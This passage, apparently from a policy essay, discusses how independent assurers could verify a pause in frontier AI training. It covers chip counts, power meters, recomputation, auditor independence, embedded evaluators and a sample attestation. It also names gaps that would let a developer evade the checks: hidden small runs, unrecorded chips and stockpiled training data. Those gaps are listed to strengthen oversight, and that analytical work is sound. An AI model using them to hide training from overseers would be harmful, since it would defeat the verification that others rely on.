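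The direct costs would be small compared with the value of the cluster. At $3 an hour for each chip, renting the cluster for 46 days would cost $331 million. Rough guesses for the checks are:

- $0.2 million to rent 64 chips for recomputation
- $0.3 million for 29 blind tests, each using 512 chips for six hours
- $0.5 million for 50 power meters
- $1 million for 20 inspectors and engineers for two months

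That comes to about $2 million, or 0.6% of the rent. A secure facility for recomputation might cost more than everything else combined, but several developers could share it.

Preparation time would probably be a bigger constraint on the checks than cost. In 2025 Baker and colleagues concluded that monitoring devices on and around chips could be evaded until research had made substantial progress, and they called for pilot programs. The tests published in 2026 are useful, but they were either simulated or run at a much smaller scale than a frontier cluster. An inventory could start immediately, but the other two checks would need trials at a real data center before anyone relied on them in a pause.

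The developer would have to let the outside body use its finished model and see some customer requests. The power readings would also reveal when its machines were busy. A developer unwilling to share its weights could instead limit the connections between its chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group but very slow ones between groups. This would allow inference to continue but make a large training run impractical.

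The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* shows that copying the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model over a link of 5 kilobits a second would take over three years. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody added another cable, and the largest models might not fit within one group.

The three checks would still miss a training job small enough to fit in the unexplained chip-days. They could also miss a run on chips that never appeared in the manufacturers' records. An engineer who knew about such a run might be the only source of evidence, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use.

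Nor could the checks stop a developer from stockpiling answers for reinforcement learning and training on them after the pause.

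## Who should check the provider, and who should appoint and pay them

Whoever counts the chips, reads the meters and reruns the inference could have the same conflicts of interest as Amazon or Google. Financial auditors have long had this problem, because the companies they audit usually pay them. US auditing rules became much stricter after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it.

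### What an auditor may not own

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, does not consider an accounting firm independent if it has any direct investment in the company it audits, including shares, bonds, notes or options. The SEC also forbids fees that depend on what the auditor finds, and it forbids most business dealings between the two companies other than the auditor's professional services. In cases the specific rules don't cover, it considers whether the auditor shares an interest with the client or would be checking its own work.

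These rules govern audits of company accounts, so they wouldn't apply to a statement about a training pause. If they did, every provider that invests in the developer would fail them. Amazon and Google each own more than 13% of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon also announced in February 2026 that it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion, and it has a computing contract with OpenAI worth about $138 billion. If Google verified a pause at Google DeepMind, it would be checking its own work.

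A provider that sold its shares in the developer would still fail, because any company that rents computers to a developer has a large business relationship with it. Oracle and SpaceX would fail for that reason alone. Investment makes the problem worse.

Auditors still use evidence from companies that would fail these tests. To check how much cash a client has, an auditor writes directly to the client's bank, so that the client can't alter the reply. The bank may have lent the client a great deal of money, but its evidence is acceptable because the auditor signs the opinion and can compare the bank's answer with other records. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion that it had claimed to hold in Asia turned out not to exist. Its auditor had for years accepted documents from a trustee instead of asking the bank.

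A cloud provider could take the bank's role by supplying telemetry, bills and a signed statement about them. A separate assurer would test this evidence and sign the conclusion that rival developers and governments rely on.

### Rules for an independent assurer

The assurer should own no shares in the developer or the provider and have no large contracts with either. Otherwise it could lose money by reporting a breach, just as Amazon could. The rule has to cover both companies because a consulting firm with no ties to Anthropic might still depend on Amazon for much of its income. International ethics rules for accountants treat a client that supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence, and the same share would be a reasonable upper limit here.

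Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes part of this rule, requiring that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's main business includes helping companies deploy AI, so it has reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

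Someone other than the developer or the provider should choose the assurer, so that neither can pick a lenient one. Anthropic has proposed a rating and assignment system to prevent such "evaluator shopping", The Decoder reported. The assurer's fee should come from a common fund, so that the assurer doesn't have to please a company to be hired again. Random assignment and central payment were part of the reforms that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful.

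Forbidding fees that depend on the result is a weaker protection. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the result. An evaluator paid a flat fee this year may still worry about next year's contract. Anthropic seems to recognize the problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called pooled or government funding better than paying Accenture itself. Financial auditing is a poor model on this point because the client still pays the auditor, although since 2002 listed US companies have had to let a committee of independent directors do the hiring.

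Rotation prevents checkers from becoming too friendly with the people they check. In the United States, the partner who leads an audit must step down after five years and cannot return for another five. A pause might last only weeks, so a better rule would bar anyone from examining the same developer or provider in two consecutive pauses.

Rotation would do less about friendships that already exist. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the standards for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself. As a judgment of METR's honesty, that seems too harsh, since METR disclosed the ties itself, but a rival developer could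 reasonably ask for a checker without them.

Limits on later employment keep checkers from going easy on a company that might hire them. US rules generally require a year's gap before a member of an audit team takes a job overseeing the client's financial reporting. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. The limits should also cover a company buying the firm that checks it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

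Finally, the assurer needs the right to publish what it finds, or those who rely on its work will see only the favorable results. Existing evaluators have often had to compromise on this.

### Evaluators inside the developers

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems similar to that of its own staff. It supplied their workspace and equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can redact non-public information.

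METR used this freedom within a month. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So an embedded evaluator can publicly disagree with its host, at least on a question of judgment.

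METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. A rival that relied on the assessment would have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

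OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In November it announced four embedded assessors, METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce, two months after its chief executive promised "employee-like access". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the assessors couldn't read the company's internal messages and had limited access to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

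Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves which Transluce employees take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can report what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those include models still in training, so under these terms Transluce could not publish evidence of a secret training run during a pause. The unredacted report would go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

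Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Under other terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that pretraining had resumed, Apollo would have to find the run itself or report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

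Neither company designed these arrangements to verify a pause. But embedded evaluators could supply information that a cloud provider lacks, because they can ask what a job is for and see whether it is changing a model's weights. For example, METR's work at OpenAI includes testing saved copies of a model from the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Amazon's meters might also reveal a job that Anthropic had hidden from its evaluators. An assurer should have both kinds of evidence and compare them.

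### What the law and export controls add

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois has passed the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A yearly audit could miss a six-week pause unless the auditor went back through the records.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The government would choose these evaluators, which would solve the problem of a developer picking its own checker. The newsletter *Transformer* reported in December that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

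The closest existing model for checking a data center comes from export controls. The US Commerce Department approves outside security consultants for some advanced computers that American companies sell abroad. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) describes one such arrangement at KAUST, a Saudi university whose supercomputer operates under US export license conditions. The paper's scheme includes continuous monitoring, regular hardware inventories and controls on which jobs may run. Much of that would be useful in a pause.

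The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal wrote the paper and also holds the consultant's role at KAUST. It discloses this interest, but its evidence that the scheme works still deserves some caution. The two showcase projects also had unusual advantages, including individually negotiated licenses and years of planning. The paper leaves open how a wider scheme should handle accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability.

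| Arrangement | Access | Who appoints | Who pays | Control over publication | Covers the cloud provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic and METR agree | METR relies mainly on donations | Anthropic can redact but not veto | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Narrower, set for each project | OpenAI and each assessor agree | Varies; Transluce takes no fee | OpenAI can request redactions | No |
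| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer's safety practices | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Depends on how the state applies the law | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Inside AI companies | The government | Probably the government | Not settled | Not as a landlord |
| Commerce-approved consultants | The data center and its users | The operator, with Commerce's approval | Probably the operator | Reports go mainly to the government | Yes, for licensed exports |

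Only the export consultants examine the operator of the computers, and they do so abroad. Nobody plays an equivalent role for an American cloud provider hosting an American developer. Google accepted external audits in the White House accord, but Mascellino describes them as covering companies' own frontier models, so they don't fill this gap.

### The panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on

Microsoft, which is both an investor in OpenAI and one of its cloud providers, has already agreed with OpenAI that a third party, rather than either company, should check a different claim. In October 2025, the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

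Until then, OpenAI's board could make this decision alone, even though declaring AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights. Under the October agreement, OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. OpenAI could have saved a lot of money by declaring it early, and Microsoft could have made a lot by disputing the declaration. Each had good reason to doubt the other's judgment, even though they were partners and Microsoft knew OpenAI's technology unusually well.

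The clause now appears to have lost its purpose. In April 2026 the companies revised their agreement again, so that OpenAI shares revenue until 2030, up to a cap, whatever its technology can do. By then they had not publicly named a panel. They evidently found a fixed date easier to accept than a difficult judgment by outsiders.

A pause could partly copy this by ending on a fixed date instead of when someone decides that AI has become safe enough. Someone would still have to check what happened before that date. In a training pause, a provider and developer that both profit from the developer's success have less reason to distrust each other than Microsoft and OpenAI did over AGI. The developer's rival is the one that needs an outside checker, but it can join the negotiation only if the developer invites it.

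The parties could appoint a panel without a government by using a method from commercial arbitration. The pausing developer and the relying party could each choose one member from an approved list, and those two would choose a third to lead the work. The provider would have no vote. It could object to a person on security grounds, but would have to give its reasons to the other members.

### A specimen attestation

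The assurer's statement has to be narrow enough to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies is getting ahead of the science, because the companies rarely make structured, falsifiable claims about risk. A claim about how much computing went into training is easier to test than a claim that a model is safe. Whether a model is "more capable" is hard to judge, as Cotra suggests, so the attestation should use a size limit instead.

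AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes an especially simple promise, that the developer will use its chips only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. This would forbid the developer from generating answers internally for reinforcement learning, which an assurer might otherwise mistake for permitted inference. The group acknowledges that developers could still generate training data in advance.

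The sample below assumes that promise has been made. It uses the same 100,000-chip cluster as before and the results of the independent checks. The other details are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Addressed to | The two other developers taking part in the pause, by name |
| Finding | In our opinion, the developer ran no training job of 10^25 FLOP or more at these sites during this period. |
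| Sites | Two data centers, containing 100,000 chips that we identified by serial number. The developer also rents from four other companies, which this statement does not cover. |
| Period | From the start of December 1 to the end of January 15 (46 days) |
| Tolerance | We could not account for 200,000 of 4.6 million chip-days, enough for about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. |
| Exceptions | A power meter covering 50,000 chips failed for nine hours on December 19. We counted those 18,750 chip-days as unexplained. We do not know whether the developer will train on its customers' data after the pause. |
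| Evidence | Our chip count and power meters; 3,200 inference records that we chose at random and recomputed; 29 blind tests, all of which the provider flagged; the provider's telemetry and bills |
| Staff knowledge | We interviewed the provider's engineers on this account and the developer's training staff. None reported an undeclared training job. |
| Signatories | The head of our team, for the finding; the provider's data center chief and lead engineer, for its records; the developer's chief executive, for its declared work and list of hosts |

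The 10^25 FLOP limit is above the tolerance. If the limit were 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the assurer could not honestly give this opinion, because a forbidden run could fit within the unexplained computing. Either the assurer would have to improve its measurements or the developers would have to accept a higher limit.

Each person signs only for what they are in a position to know. The lead engineer signs because, at Boeing, warnings from technical staff sometimes went no further than their managers. US law already requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its accounts personally, so asking executives to sign would not be unusual.

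### How sure the assurer has to be

Accountants give two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the accountant tests enough evidence to write "in our opinion", as the specimen does. Limited assurance takes less work, often mostly interviews and comparisons of records, and the accountant writes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the statement is wrong.

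A reader could easily overlook the difference between limited and reasonable assurance. Suppose that developers break 200 of 1,000 pauses, and that limited assurance would catch 40% of those breaches and reasonable assurance 95%. A clean report would then lower the chance of a breach from 20% to 13.0% with limited assurance, and to 1.2% with reasonable assurance. The catch rates are guesses, but they show why anyone relying on a report should check which kind of assurance it gives before reading the finding.

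For a pause this winter, an assurer could probably give reasonable assurance about the number of chips at the listed sites. It could give only limited assurance about large training jobs, because nobody has yet tested the power meters and recomputation on a full-size cluster. The list of hosts should also get limited assurance, because the assurer would depend heavily on the developer to name them. The specimen's finding is therefore a goal for after trials.

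An assurer also needs a way to say that it doesn't know. If a provider refused access to its meters, the assurer could issue the equivalent of a financial auditor's disclaimer, a statement that there was too little evidence for an opinion. Relying parties should treat this as a failed check, not as a neutral result. Suppose 90% of the developers that break a pause refuse to provide some important evidence, compared with 10% of those that keep it. Of the 260 refusals in the same 1,000 pauses, 180 would come from developers in breach, so a refusal would raise the chance of a breach to 69%.

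Honest companies may have good reasons to refuse, such as protecting another customer in the same building. They could have five working days to offer a substitute, such as moving a meter. After that, the assurer would publish the disclaimer.

If the assurer found a breach, it would issue an adverse opinion. The developer could add an explanation but not block publication, as with the provider's own reports. The pause agreement should state in advance the consequences of an adverse opinion, most obviously that the other developers may resume training. The developer could try to dismiss the assurer before it reported. Listed US companies must disclose a change of auditor within four business days, and the same rule would be useful here.

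### Cost, secrecy, expertise and government pressure

Cost is the weakest of the usual objections. Direct checks on one 100,000-chip cluster might cost about $2 million, excluding a secure facility for recomputation. If Anthropic continued to spend about $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, a 0.1% levy on that spending would raise $40 million a year from one developer. Donors have already committed larger sums to evaluation. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

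The risk of leaks is a more serious objection. An assurer would hold information that competitors and foreign governments want, and a small nonprofit is an easier target than Amazon. In two security incidents at METR this year, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The assurer should therefore examine weights and telemetry inside the provider's or developer's buildings and take away only its results. The developer could redact trade secrets from the evidence, but it should not be allowed to redact the finding, tolerance or exceptions. These reveal much less than METR's assessment of how Anthropic does its research.

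Finding enough qualified people may be the hardest part. If each cluster needed 20 inspectors and engineers, a joint pause covering ten clusters would need 200. By comparison, METR has six people inside Anthropic. Most people who can read telemetry from Google's TPUs probably work or used to work at Google, so strict employment rules would exclude the people best able to do the job. Rotating inspectors would make the shortage worse.

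Some compromise seems unavoidable. Former Google engineers could examine Amazon if they had sold their Google shares, since Google also owns part of Anthropic. Universities and national laboratories could supply other examiners. The assurer could have provider staff operate the equipment while its own people chose the samples and kept the results. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said access is not much use without expertise and repeatable tests.

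A government could provide staff, money and legal powers, but it might have its own reasons to influence the result. The Commerce Department, which approves the export consultants, also runs a program to promote exports of American AI. A US agency might not want to announce that a leading American company had broken its promise. It might also use an investigation to punish a company that had annoyed the president.

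The AI Futures Project sees less danger of this when rules limit computing than when they depend on someone's assessment of risk, because a computing limit applies equally to every company. An official would find it harder to manipulate a count of chip-days than a judgment about whether a model was dangerous, which is another reason to keep the attestation narrow. Some danger would remain, because an official could still choose which sites to inspect.

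Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry jointly set standards for evaluators and ensure that evaluators are funded. For a pause among American companies, that could work if a public body managed the fund and the list of approved assurers, while a lottery or a panel chose the team for each pause. A foreign government such as China's would have little reason to rely on an assurer that Washington had approved to examine American companies, however carefully the fund was run. It would probably insist on naming some of the inspectors, and the United States would expect the same in Chinese data centers.
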